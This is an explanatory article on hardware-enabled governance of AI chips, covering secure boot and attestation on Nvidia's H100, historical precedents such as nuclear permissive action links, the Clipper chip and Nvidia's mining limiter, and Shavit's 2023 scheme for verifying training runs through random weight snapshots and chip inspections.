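# Hardware-enabled governance of AI chips: how the proposals developed from 2023 to 2026

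## How a rule can be built into a chip

Hardware-enabled governance of AI uses features in AI chips to check or enforce rules on how people build and run AI systems. AI chips are data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100, designed to train and run large AI models. A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) can be in the chip's circuits, in its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) or in the enclosure around it. Depending on the design, it lets an owner prove what a chip did, shows where the chip is, or stops the chip from working without permission.

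### Why chips are a point of control

Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers as the model processes an enormous amount of data. A single processor would take too long, so developers split the arithmetic across thousands of AI chips connected by very fast links. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 such systems, reports that the leading ones each have over 100,000 AI chips and hardware costs in the billions of dollars. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the think tank IAPS, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 40% of the growth in training computation came from using more chips, 27% from faster chips and 33% from longer training runs.

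Few firms make AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates the wafers that do the computing and packages them with fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's supply of both this memory and advanced packaging in 2025.

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue for governing hardware because a chip, unlike data and algorithms, is a physical object that can't be copied and sent across the world, and only one party can hold it at a time. Most of the firms in the chip supply chain are also in the United States or countries allied with it. A rule for high-end data-centre AI chips would leave nearly all other computing unaffected, since these chips made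 up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

The control is far from complete, though. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* includes China's Huawei among the five designers that together account for the large majority of AI computing capacity, and a mechanism in Nvidia's chips does not affect Huawei's. Chips already in data centres are another gap. O'Gara and colleagues warn that every year of delay adds to the stock of chips without a mechanism, so they favour methods that can work on existing hardware over ones that need a new chip design.

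### From power-on to a signed report

Suppose the owner of an H100 in a data centre abroad switches it on. Whoever has to check compliance with a rule runs a remote server and wants to know whether the chip is a genuine H100 and which firmware it is running. But everything the server receives passes through equipment that the owner controls.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked out much of how the H100 handles this. Nvidia publishes few details, so they relied on open driver code, intercepted traffic and patents. Some of the inner steps are still inferred.

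During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret number called the Device Identity Key into fuses on the chip, which nobody can reset afterwards. The number is different for every chip, and according to Gu and colleagues, only one small security processor on the chip can read it. It is a private key for producing digital signatures, which anyone with the matching public key can check without learning the secret. Nvidia also signs a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a real Nvidia GPU. A chain of further certificates links this one to a single root certificate that Nvidia controls. With a copy of that root certificate, the distant server can recognise any H100 without holding a secret of its own.

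**Signed firmware and secure boot.** When an H100 powers on, it first runs code that was fixed in read-only memory at the factory. That code checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and each piece then checks the one after it. A unit called the Foundation Security Processor starts early and verifies the first firmware for the processor that manages the GPU, and that firmware verifies the larger management program. If the owner has changed even one byte of a piece of firmware, the signature no longer matches and that piece does not start.

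Secure boot makes it possible to build a rule into a chip. Nvidia could write firmware that halts the chip when it lacks a valid licence, or that slows its links to other chips. An owner who deleted the instruction would break the firmware's signature, so only someone with Nvidia's signing key can add or remove the rule.

**Protection against rollback.** A firmware signature stays valid after the firmware becomes obsolete. Suppose last year's version had a flaw that let owners skip the licence check, and this year's version fixes it. The owner of our H100 can try to reinstall last year's version, which still carries a genuine signature. The remedy is to store the oldest acceptable version number in a counter that can only go up, and to have the boot code reject anything older.

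O'Gara and colleagues describe counters of this kind for licences. In one design, the chip burns one fuse for each step, so nobody can turn the count back. Because the number of fuses is limited, this method only suits numbers that rarely change, such as firmware versions. A counter in ordinary flash memory can go higher, but its designer must account for an owner who cuts the power while the chip is saving a new value.

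**Remote attestation.** Once the H100 is running, the server requests proof. The chip combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. A measurement is a hash, a short string computed from a piece of software that changes if the software is altered. The chip uses the attestation key to sign a report containing 64 measurement records. The request should include a new random number for the chip to put in the signed report. Otherwise, the owner could reply with an old report.

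Checking the report takes several steps:

- The verifier follows the certificates from the chip up to Nvidia's root, using its own copy of the root because the one supplied by the machine could be a fake.
- It asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
- It checks the signature on the report.
- It fetches Nvidia's list of permitted measurements for that firmware and compares the two, record by record. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

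In the setup Gu and colleagues studied, the program that does this checking runs in a protected part of the same machine as the GPU. A distant server therefore also needs evidence about the machine's main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how, on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, a remote party checks a signed report from the Intel processor together with the one from the GPU.

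After these steps, the server's operator knows that a genuine H100 is running approved firmware, but not where the chip is or what model it is training. O'Gara and colleagues suggest checking the location by having a server at a known place measure how long a signed reply from the chip takes to come back. Measuring how much work the chip has done would require meters that its user cannot reset, but users can reset the performance counters on today's chips.

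A **trusted execution environment** (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose code and data the machine's operator can neither read nor alter. It is useful for rules that concern the contents of a computation, which its owner will want to keep secret. The hardware encrypts the protected memory with keys that the operating system never holds, and attestation lets an outsider confirm which software is inside. On the H100, data leave the main processor encrypted, cross a connection that the designers treat as untrusted, and are decrypted only in a protected region of the GPU's memory.

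Nvidia sells trusted execution environments (TEEs) to customers who run their models on someone else's machines. O'Gara and colleagues think regulators could use them too. An official could test a model inside a TEE without seeing the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or showing the developer the tests.

Gu and colleagues tested this protection by reading the H100's whole range of control registers from the host machine, as a hostile administrator might. With protection off, 7.94% of the reads returned non-zero values; with it on, 0.02% did. That still left 1,042 readable fields that Nvidia has not publicly documented. They also found that the H100 encrypts the content of certain commands but leaves most of the accompanying bookkeeping data unencrypted, so an attacker could watch the traffic and perhaps reorder or repeat commands. None of this breaks the chip's identity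 key. The secrecy of the design may be a bigger obstacle than these weaknesses for a government deciding whether to trust the system.

**Packaging.** Every step so far depends on the chip not having been opened. Tamper-evident packaging makes tampering leave marks that an inspector can quickly find, but it does not stop an attacker and is useful only if someone inspects the chip. O'Gara and colleagues call packaging "tamper-proof" if tampering is beyond the means and budget of any relevant attacker, and "tamper-resistant" in the more common case where only some attackers could manage it.

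The stronger designs react to an intrusion. A fine mesh of conductors around an H100 could detect a drill and cause the chip's keys to be erased, after which the chip could no longer start or identify itself. Some commercial security modules already erase their keys this way. In more drastic proposals, an intrusion would blow essential fuses or ignite a reactive film on the surface of the silicon.

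A mesh needs power, so an attacker might wait until the battery is flat. One solution is to compute a key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure, so that opening it produces the wrong key even if the chip is off. Engineers developed many of these methods for smart cards and microcontrollers, and they are harder to use on AI chips. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and the heat has to escape through the same barrier that keeps intruders out. False alarms are also a problem, because a rate that is negligible for one chip could keep interrupting a training run on thousands.

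### When the owner is the attacker

These features came to market to protect a chip's user from thieves, hackers and prying cloud operators, but governance requires them to work against a user who may try to defeat them. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found much of the needed functionality already on commercial chips. It noted, however, that the commercial versions are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

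Chip makers and the researchers who rely on their hardware openly state that their security claims don't cover some physical attacks. The threat model for Nvidia's TEE covers an attacker who controls the operating system, installs other firmware or pulls the GPU out of its slot. It excludes one who cuts open the package to probe the wiring, because Nvidia considers this hard and says it will probably ruin the chip. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to the properties of large models, assumes the H100 hardware is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks. In 2025, academics showed that a device on the memory bus could defeat the encryption of Intel's server processors for some data. Intel responded in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement by repeating that such physical attacks were out of scope.

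The risk of ruining an expensive chip is a real deterrent for a company renting out servers, but a state can buy a hundred H100s and ruin ninety-nine while learning to extract a chip's key. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the tools are also getting cheaper, including the electron microscopes that image a chip's circuits and the ion beams that alter them. With a copy of the key, an attacker could use an ordinary computer to sign reports as if they came from the H100 and list any firmware in them, and the distant server would accept the signature. Each chip has its own key, so the attacker would have to repeat the extraction for every chip, unless the work on the first few uncovered a flaw in the boot code that they all share.

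A cruder way to avoid reporting is to unplug the network cable. Commercial trusted execution environments (TEEs) do not guarantee that a machine will stay available, so a rule that depends on reports also needs a consequence for failing to report, such as a licence that expires or a legal penalty.

### Two purposes

Proposals for rules in hardware have had two purposes. One is to let rivals verify an agreement on AI development, such as a agreement between two governments not to train models above a certain size. The Prover, the party that must show it kept the rule, wants to convince the Verifier while revealing as little as possible about its models and data. Attestation and TEEs suit that situation fairly well, but the root certificate belongs to Nvidia, an American company. A rival of the United States would therefore have to trust Nvidia, examine the design, or insist on some form of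 joint control. For joint control, O'Gara and colleagues suggest chips that reject any update to the mechanism unless several countries have approved it.

The other purpose is to prevent diversion, the movement of a legally exported chip to a user or country barred from having it. Whoever ends up with a diverted chip has no wish to prove anything, so location checks and expiring licences matter more for this purpose than private proofs about training runs. A government can impose these measures on its own firms without any rival's consent, which makes this purpose much easier to start on than the first.

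On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips (export class 3A090) and computers containing them (4A090) to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower links between chips (400 gigabytes per second instead of 600) kept them outside the thresholds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In an October 2023 rule, BIS redrew the thresholds to cover such chips, extended the controls to more countries, and invited comments on technical safeguards in the hardware (Bureau of Industry and Security 2023).

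The two purposes were never wholly separate. In January 2024, CNAS named export enforcement as the promising near-term use and international agreements as a later one. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that good enough monitoring could make some export controls unnecessary, because who holds a chip would then matter less, though governments might need extremely high confidence before rolling back any controls.

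## Rules in hardware before 2023

Governments and companies had been building rules into equipment for about sixty years before researchers developed a scheme for AI chips. The AI proposals of 2023 and 2024 cite a few of these earlier devices. Critics later made other comparisons.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Around 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them for use by allied forces. By law only the president could authorise their use, but it was unclear how much control the United States had in practice over weapons stored abroad. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) writes that distrust of allies was the original motive for the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code.

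In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether in American or allied hands (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). An accompanying memorandum by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described what the equipment could do. Bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened on a preset number. Some bombs could not take this lock at short notice, so Wiesner proposed a mechanical combination lock over the socket for their arming plug. Either a distant headquarters or the American officer guarding the weapon could hold the number, so the same lock could enforce a strict policy or almost none. Wiesner estimated that the full programme would cost about $23 million and expected it to be finished by August 1964.

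He distinguished four aims, each technically harder than the one before:

- stopping a deranged individual;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat;
- making a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop the individual and certainly deter the troops. The last aim required a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to get around the lock, and no such weapon existed yet. A diverted AI chip poses the same problem.

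The armed forces strongly opposed PALs at first. According to Bellovin, officers resented the implied distrust and feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable. They later accepted PALs because locked weapons could go closer to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Installation was slower than Wiesner had hoped. Some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, and half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981. Early models were difficult but possible to bypass. Bellovin found no sign that anyone could bypass the newest type, which permanently disables the weapon after too many wrong codes. According to a well-known story, the launch code for American missiles was once eight zeros, but Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that the story confuses PALs with separate "use control systems".

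Bellovin worked from unclassified sources and admitted that he knew nothing definite about how PALs work inside. He inferred that the vital secret is not in the PAL, so a thief could not learn how to arm the weapon by taking the PAL apart. An AI chip that checks licences could share this property because it needs only the issuer's public key, but a chip that signs reports about itself could not, because it must contain the secret key it signs with.

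The digital signatures in today's chips use public-key cryptography, which may have originated partly in work on PALs. A retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency (NSA) claimed that Kennedy's order led the agency to invent it in the 1960s. Bellovin looked for evidence and found nothing conclusive.

In 1971 the United States offered the Soviet Union its PAL technology for locking nuclear weapons. The Soviets had good reason to want their weapons secure, but they declined. They preferred "people watching people who watched still other people", with the army, the KGB and a political officer sharing control.

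### Conditions on exported supercomputers

Supercomputers posed a similar problem to AI chips during the Cold War, because Washington wanted to sell them abroad without helping anyone design nuclear weapons. According to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), the US sold India a Cray X-MP for weather forecasting under strict conditions and kept the machine under direct US security until 1994. Officials also worried about who used supercomputers in the US. Records released by the CIA describe an interagency group discussing access by nationals of countries barred under COCOM, the Western system of export controls against the communist bloc. The options included keeping them off machines at American universities and companies altogether, or allowing indirect access while the machines' managers monitored what they did.

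The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives the standard terms in a later form, from after the Cold War. To get a machine, the buyer had to sign a plan with conditions such as these:

- The computer runs only work that BIS has approved, and none on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to carry them.
- The buyer does not move it, upgrade it or combine it with other equipment to raise its performance without permission.
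- Software on the machine limits usage and logs it, and the buyer keeps the records for at least two years.
- Security staff monitor the machine round the clock, inspect programs where necessary and remove any that break the terms.
- Nobody uses it remotely unless BIS agrees.
- US officials may inspect on short notice, read the logs and analyse any program that has run.

Much of this reappears in the proposals for AI chips, including usage records that an inspector can check and limits on joining machines together. But no cryptographic key enforced the earlier terms. The people who ran the logging software and guarded the passwords worked for the buyer, so a government that wanted to cheat could have had them falsify the records. Inspections were the main protection against that.

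Some people considered the safeguards and other restrictions on supercomputer exports ineffective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. Many machines became exempt because computers got faster and the government raised its thresholds. In one case, described in the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, a US review group voted against a sale to a classified Israeli site that American staff could not enter. The government then stopped counting computers below 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) as supercomputers, so they no longer needed a security plan and the sale could go ahead.

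Johnston (1998) attributes the loosening to advocates of trade, who won almost every argument in the early Clinton years because there was no urgent threat. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* reports that sales above 10,000 MTOPS to a middle group of countries, including China, India and Pakistan, could still require extra safeguards at the user's site. A rule for AI chips that depends on a fixed performance number would face the same pressure with every new generation of hardware.

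### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt telephone calls and data while letting law enforcement listen in. Before communicating, two chips agreed on a session key, the secret number used to encrypt that conversation. Each encrypted message stream carried a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), which contained the chip's serial number, an encrypted copy of the session key and a short checksum (Blaze, 2011, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*).

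An agency with a wiretap would decrypt the LEAF to learn the chip's serial number, then take that number to two escrow agencies. Each escrow agency held one share of the chip's own key, and both shares were needed to reconstruct it. The agency with the wiretap would then use that key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the conversation.

The Clipper chip had to preserve wiretap access even if its user wanted the encryption without the wiretap. The chip was therefore tamper-resistant, and its cipher, Skipjack, was secret. A receiving chip also would not decrypt anything until it had a valid Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF) for the current session.

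The government could not easily force companies to adopt Clipper, so it used incentives. Strong encryption counted as a munition and needed an export licence, but companies could freely export products with Clipper. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone scrambler with ordinary encryption. The government persuaded the company to switch to Clipper and promised to buy a significant quantity. AT&T recalled the original models. It remained the only company to make a full product around the chip.

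Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found in 1994 that the enforcement was weak. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so a user could find, in about 65,000 attempts, a false LEAF that the receiving chip would accept. The two parties would then have strong encryption, and the escrowed key would be useless. The attack used only the chip's normal interface, so he didn't have to open the chip. Its tamper resistance protected its secrets but did not stop users from evading the escrow rule.

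Blaze thinks Clipper might have failed anyway, because a database of everyone's keys would have attracted spies, and because software was making encryption nearly free while Clipper required an expensive chip. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes immediate opposition from technical experts, privacy advocates and industry leaders, and later from politicians of both parties. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* adds court challenges and conflict with Congress to the possible causes, and finds that earlier work had done little to compare their importance. The digital rights group EFF says the Clipper proposal was dead by 1996. The government kept trying to revive key escrow in other forms until the end of the decade, when it gave up and relaxed its export rules.

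Clipper is closer to an AI-chip mechanism than PALs are, since private customers would have bought the hardware and had reasons to defeat it. An AI-chip mechanism would be harder to avoid than Clipper, because anyone who disliked Clipper could encrypt with software on an ordinary computer, while someone who wants to train a frontier model has few good substitutes for advanced chips.

### Trusted computing and digital rights management

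Signed firmware, remote attestation and protected execution environments are techniques of trusted computing, which uses hardware to establish which software a machine is running. Digital rights management (DRM) uses similar methods to limit what customers can do with films, games or programs they have paid for. In both, the manufacturer or publisher usually keeps the signing keys. DRM, like chip governance, has to restrict the person who holds the device.

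An iPhone, for example, normally runs only programs that carry an approved signature. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying the training of large models, cites Apple's App Store as a precedent for one variant of its scheme. In that variant, a trusted server would have to check and sign a developer's code before an AI chip would run it.

The security record of such systems is mixed. Rohlf (2024), a security specialist sceptical of the AI proposals, points to many past vulnerabilities in trusted execution environments, some from ordinary programming errors and others from flawed cryptographic design. He agrees with CNAS that the Secure Enclave, the iPhone's protected processor, has largely held up against attack. He also notes that Intel has sold products with hardware features it could switch on or off remotely, so the licensing part of the idea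 was not new either.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021 Nvidia built a restriction on cryptocurrency mining into its graphics cards. Miners earn coins by running enormous numbers of hash calculations, and they were competing with gamers for the same hardware. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that its new RTX 3060 would mine at half speed and that the company would sell miners a separate line of processors.

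The driver, or operating software, for Nvidia's RTX 3060 graphics card checked for features of the algorithm used to mine Ether, the Ethereum network's currency. When it detected them, it cut mining efficiency by roughly 50%. Mining with unrelated algorithms ran at full speed (ITPro, *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*).

Nvidia said that the driver, the chip and the firmware checked one another in a "secure handshake" that prevented anyone from removing the RTX 3060's hash rate limit. AnandTech, in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, doubted that the limit would last, calling it "driver-based DRM" and warning that one successful attack could unlock every RTX 3060. Miners did defeat it. TechRadar, in *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, reported an image of a card running at 45 million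 hashes a second, compared with 20 to 25 million under the limit.

Nvidia had everything a chip-governance scheme would need from a manufacturer. It designed the chip, wrote the firmware and driver, and had a commercial reason to enforce its limit on Ether mining. Mining was also easy to detect because it used one published algorithm. By contrast, Shavit concedes that a chip has no straightforward way to tell whether it is training a neural network or, say, modelling the climate.

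### Which precedents the AI proposals used

Shavit cites the mining limit in a footnote as an existing use of firmware similar to what he proposes. The limit is evidence that a chipmaker can ship such a restriction, but he does not mention there that users defeated it. He gives the limit and the App Store as precedents for controlling what runs on the chip, and he models the wider system on nuclear inspection. He does not mention PALs, the supercomputer safeguards or Clipper in his design for the chip, even though the supercomputer plans included a clear forerunner of his activity logs.

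CNAS reviewed the track record of similar technology in its January 2024 report and cited the iPhone's Secure Enclave as an encouraging example. In April 2024 Rohlf criticized the proposals from CNAS and the think tank RAND, comparing them to DRM. Nvidia later argued against kill switches in *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware*, saying that the mere existence of government backdoors had undermined users' confidence in security, an argument that fits the Clipper chip well.

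The precedents support different conclusions. Commercial security chips suggest that the technology exists and sometimes works, while Clipper and the mining limit show that a rule can fare badly when customers want to escape it. PALs are the best evidence that locks can be durable, but the nuclear weapons they locked stayed under military guard, and exported chips would not.

### Computing power enters AI policy

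Writers on AI policy instead approached hardware by asking what governments could control. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most accounts of AI treated computing power only as something whose growth had made recent progress possible. He thought it mattered who made the chips, and where. In 2015 about three-quarters of the world's advanced manufacturing capacity was in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and China, while many leading design firms were American.

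From this he argued that hardware production is more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor and less able to evade control. He also argued that principles for responsible AI would become harder to enforce as more people used the technology, so policy on computing power could become more useful. Later proposals repeated this argument, and Shavit credits him with early work on the subject.

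In his conclusion, Hwang discussed mostly conventional policy tools. He expected export controls and trade policy to play a large part, along with industrial policy to secure a country's own supply of chips. He came nearest to on-chip governance when he suggested that regulations and industry standards might favour particular hardware architectures for AI products. He also warned that the opportunity might not last, because methods that learn from fewer examples could reduce the need for computing power, and anxiety about access to hardware might push researchers to find them.

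Two years later, Brundage and colleagues discussed security features on the chips themselves in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They wanted AI developers to be able to make claims about their systems that outsiders could check. They noted that general-purpose processors had protected execution environments, but developers increasingly trained models on specialised accelerators that lacked them.

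In one small cited test, the protection had a modest effect on speed and accuracy. Training an image-recognition model inside a protected part of an ordinary processor took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data, against 12.3 minutes without protection, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. Moving the protection to accelerators looked harder, because a chipmaker would have to pay for new security work on each design and might sell only a small batch before replacing it. Some accelerators might need an entirely different kind of protection.

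Brundage and colleagues recommended that industry and universities develop security features for AI accelerators. They were especially interested in a guarantee, backed by remote attestation, that a model would never leave a particular chip. This would help developers prevent theft and could become a building block for more complex privacy and security policies. Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator, later included a protected execution environment.

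The proposal by Brundage and colleagues on measuring computing power came closer to arms control. Developers had no standard way to report how much computation a project used, and techniques such as mixing high- and low-precision arithmetic made the totals hard to compare. The researchers asked at least one AI laboratory to account in great detail for the computing power used in a single project, as a trial. With reliable figures, an auditor might notice that a company owned far more computing power than it had reported using, and ask how it had used the rest.

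In 2020, an auditor could not have used AI chips to check a developer's account of a training run. Neither Hwang nor Brundage and colleagues had specified what a chip should record about the run, or how an auditor could compare that record with the developer's account without seeing the model. They also had not calculated how many chips an auditor would need to examine to catch a large hidden run. A usable design would also have to deal with owners who tampered with their chips or secretly bought extra ones.

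## Verifying training runs for a treaty: the 2023 proposals

In March 2023 Shavit, a researcher at Harvard University, proposed a system to fill these gaps. He intended it for governments overseeing the companies in their territory and for countries checking that others were keeping an agreement. In both cases he assumed that the Prover might gain from breaking the rules but would do so only if it could still appear to comply. Refusing an inspection would therefore count as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

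A treaty might limit the total computation in a training run, ban some kinds of training data (such as code for exploiting security flaws), or require developers to stop training when a model reaches a certain score on an agreed test. It could also combine conditions, for example by applying the test only to models that had learned to write code through a large amount of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for their own attempts).

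### Random snapshots

A large model has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide them among many chips. During training, each chip holds the latest version of its share, a "shard" of millions or billions of numbers. In Shavit's design, the firmware briefly freezes the chip at random times and sends a copy of the shard to storage that the Prover controls. The firmware also computes a hash of the shard. To keep the Prover from altering the hash, the firmware either stores it in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to or sends it, signed by the chip, to a server that the Verifier trusts.

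The Verifier learns practically nothing about the model from a hash, but the Prover is committed to the hashed shard, because nobody could find a different one that produces the same hash. Snapshots have to be taken at random times, since a Prover who knew when the next one was due could swap in harmless weights just before it.

Snapshots slow training, because the other chips in the run may have to wait for the frozen one. Shavit's examples assume an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. He suggests logging a copy of the running program as well, so that the Verifier can work out the memory layout later.

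The chip must also accept only signed firmware that keeps the log. Miners had got around Nvidia's firmware limit in 2021. Shavit wanted his system to work against tougher opponents, including state hackers, so he also requires that some of the chips be examined for signs of tampering.

### From a snapshot to a training run

The Verifier cannot use a shard alone to determine what the rest of the model contains or what data it was trained on. Shavit would therefore require the Prover to keep a transcript of every training run, containing the code and settings, the training data in the order the model processed them, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved at intervals. For each snapshot the Verifier finds, the Prover must provide the transcript of a run that would have produced it.

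Nobody could produce a match by luck, because a shard of a million weights has 2^1,000,000 possible values even after each weight is rounded to a single bit, and the data and settings determine almost exactly which one results. Once the Verifier trusts a transcript, it can determine how much computation the run used, inspect the data and test the finished model.

Establishing that trust is the hard part, because rerunning the whole training process would take as much computation as the original run, and small variations in the hardware would make the results diverge. Shavit started from Proof-of-Learning, a method Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for settling who owns a model. The Verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, it starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training steps that the transcript lists between the two, and compares the result with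 the later checkpoint. It accepts the segment if they differ by less than a small tolerance that allows for hardware noise. Other researchers soon found ways to fool the original version of Proof-of-Learning.

A treaty needs a stronger check than an ownership dispute does, because a Prover hiding a forbidden run has the real training transcript to work from and might be willing to spend twice the cost of training to avoid detection. A thief claiming someone else's model has never seen the real transcript and has little reason to spend more on a forgery than the model cost to train.

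Shavit calls the stronger requirement Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A method that meets it accepts nearly every honest transcript. It is "J-efficient" if the Verifier can carry it out in time J, and "F-hard" if nobody can, in less than time F, forge a substantially different transcript that passes with more than a set probability. A good method would have a small J and a very large F. Shavit did not have one with a proof behind it, but he suggested several defences:

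- **Fixed starting points.** A Prover could report one long run as several short ones, each "starting" where the last one ended. To prevent this, every run would have to begin from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed.
- **Commitment in advance.** The chip could log a hash of the data and settings before training begins, when the Prover doesn't yet know what the snapshots will contain. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, because much of the data comes into existence only during training.
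- **Secret tests.** The Verifier could keep some of its checks to itself, as nuclear inspectors do. A Prover would then have to commit to a forged transcript without knowing what tests it had to pass.

Developers would not want to hand over their data and weights, so the Prover at first gives the Verifier only hashes of the transcript. The two sides then use a "trusted cluster", a set of chips with no connection to the outside world that a neutral party runs or both sides oversee. The Prover loads the real transcript into the cluster, which checks that it matches the hashes, repeats the selected segments and reports only whether the Prover passed. The cluster can also test the model against the treaty's rules.

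Such a cluster would need chips similar enough to the Prover's to reproduce its training steps, which Shavit expected to be difficult. The Prover would also have to store checkpoints that can each take up terabytes. He thought developers would accept a 1% increase in their computing costs much more readily than a 20% increase.

### A directory of chips

A Prover could avoid all of this by training on chips that the Verifier didn't know about. Shavit therefore proposed an international directory of who owns each AI chip.

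Tracking would begin at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the range that efficient AI training requires. Governments would monitor production there and follow each wafer through cutting and packaging, which happen at many more sites. The last holder would be responsible for anything that went missing. The directory would list each finished chip's unique number and its owner, and owners would report any sale or loss.

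Inspectors would then pick chips at random from the directory. They could visit the data centre, or the Prover could remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site. The inspectors would check each chip's serial number, which would also confirm that the Prover hadn't secretly sold the chip. They would then compare the hashes in the chip's log with the transcripts the Prover had reported. Finally, they would examine the packaging and the logging mechanism. Shavit argued that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide.

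### How many chips to inspect

One chip with an incriminating snapshot is enough to expose a run, as is one with signs of tampering, so the inspectors can work from a sample. Shavit's Equation 1 gives its size:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm / T

The symbols have these meanings:

- **s** is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- **p** is the probability with which the Verifier wants to catch a forbidden run.
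- **H** is the amount of computation in the run, in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic).
- **a** is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day.
- **T** is the length of the run in days.
- **C** is the number of chips the Prover owns.
- **f** is the average number of snapshots that a chip saves in a day.
- **Tm** is the length of a monitoring period in days, and so the longest the Verifier is willing to wait after a run ends before catching it.

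The run needs at least H/(aT) chips to finish in T days. Dividing this number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. The chance that all s inspections miss is one minus that product, raised to the power s, and the Verifier wants this to be at most 1 − p. Taking logarithms gives the fraction in the equation, and the factor Tm/T spreads the inspections over several periods if the run is long.

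One of Shavit's examples is a projected model with 280 billion parameters (weights), trained with the same balance of model size and training data that DeepMind used for its Chinchilla model. Training this "Chinchilla-280B" takes H = 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100 performs a = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day at full speed, so the run needs about 114,600 chip-days, or 3,819 chips for 30 days.

If the Prover owns C = 100,000 chips, a random chip has a 3.8% chance of having taken part. With f = 0.1 and Tm = 30, a participating chip has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot, so each inspection has about a 3.6% chance of succeeding. For p = 0.9, the equation gives about 62 chips a month, or about 758 a year.

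Shavit's own table says 771. That matches the common approximation log(1 − x) ≈ −x, which makes the required sample slightly too large. The difference grows when a run would occupy much of the Prover's stock, but it always errs towards more inspections. His figures for other runs, all with a 30-day period and 90% detection, are:

| Training run | FLOP | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
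|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3.14 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2.56 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T (projected) | 1.3 × 10^28 | – | 58 |

Large training runs are easy to catch because they use so many chips. To find a smaller run, the size of GPT-3, inspectors would have to examine the equivalent of almost a quarter of the chip stock every year.

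The equation's guarantee covers only training runs of at least twice the treaty's limit. If the limit is H operations, a snapshot from the first H doesn't prove a violation, because the Prover could legally have stopped there. A run of 2H also leaves incriminating snapshots from its second half. To catch runs at the limit itself, the Verifier has to use H/2 instead of H in the equation, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

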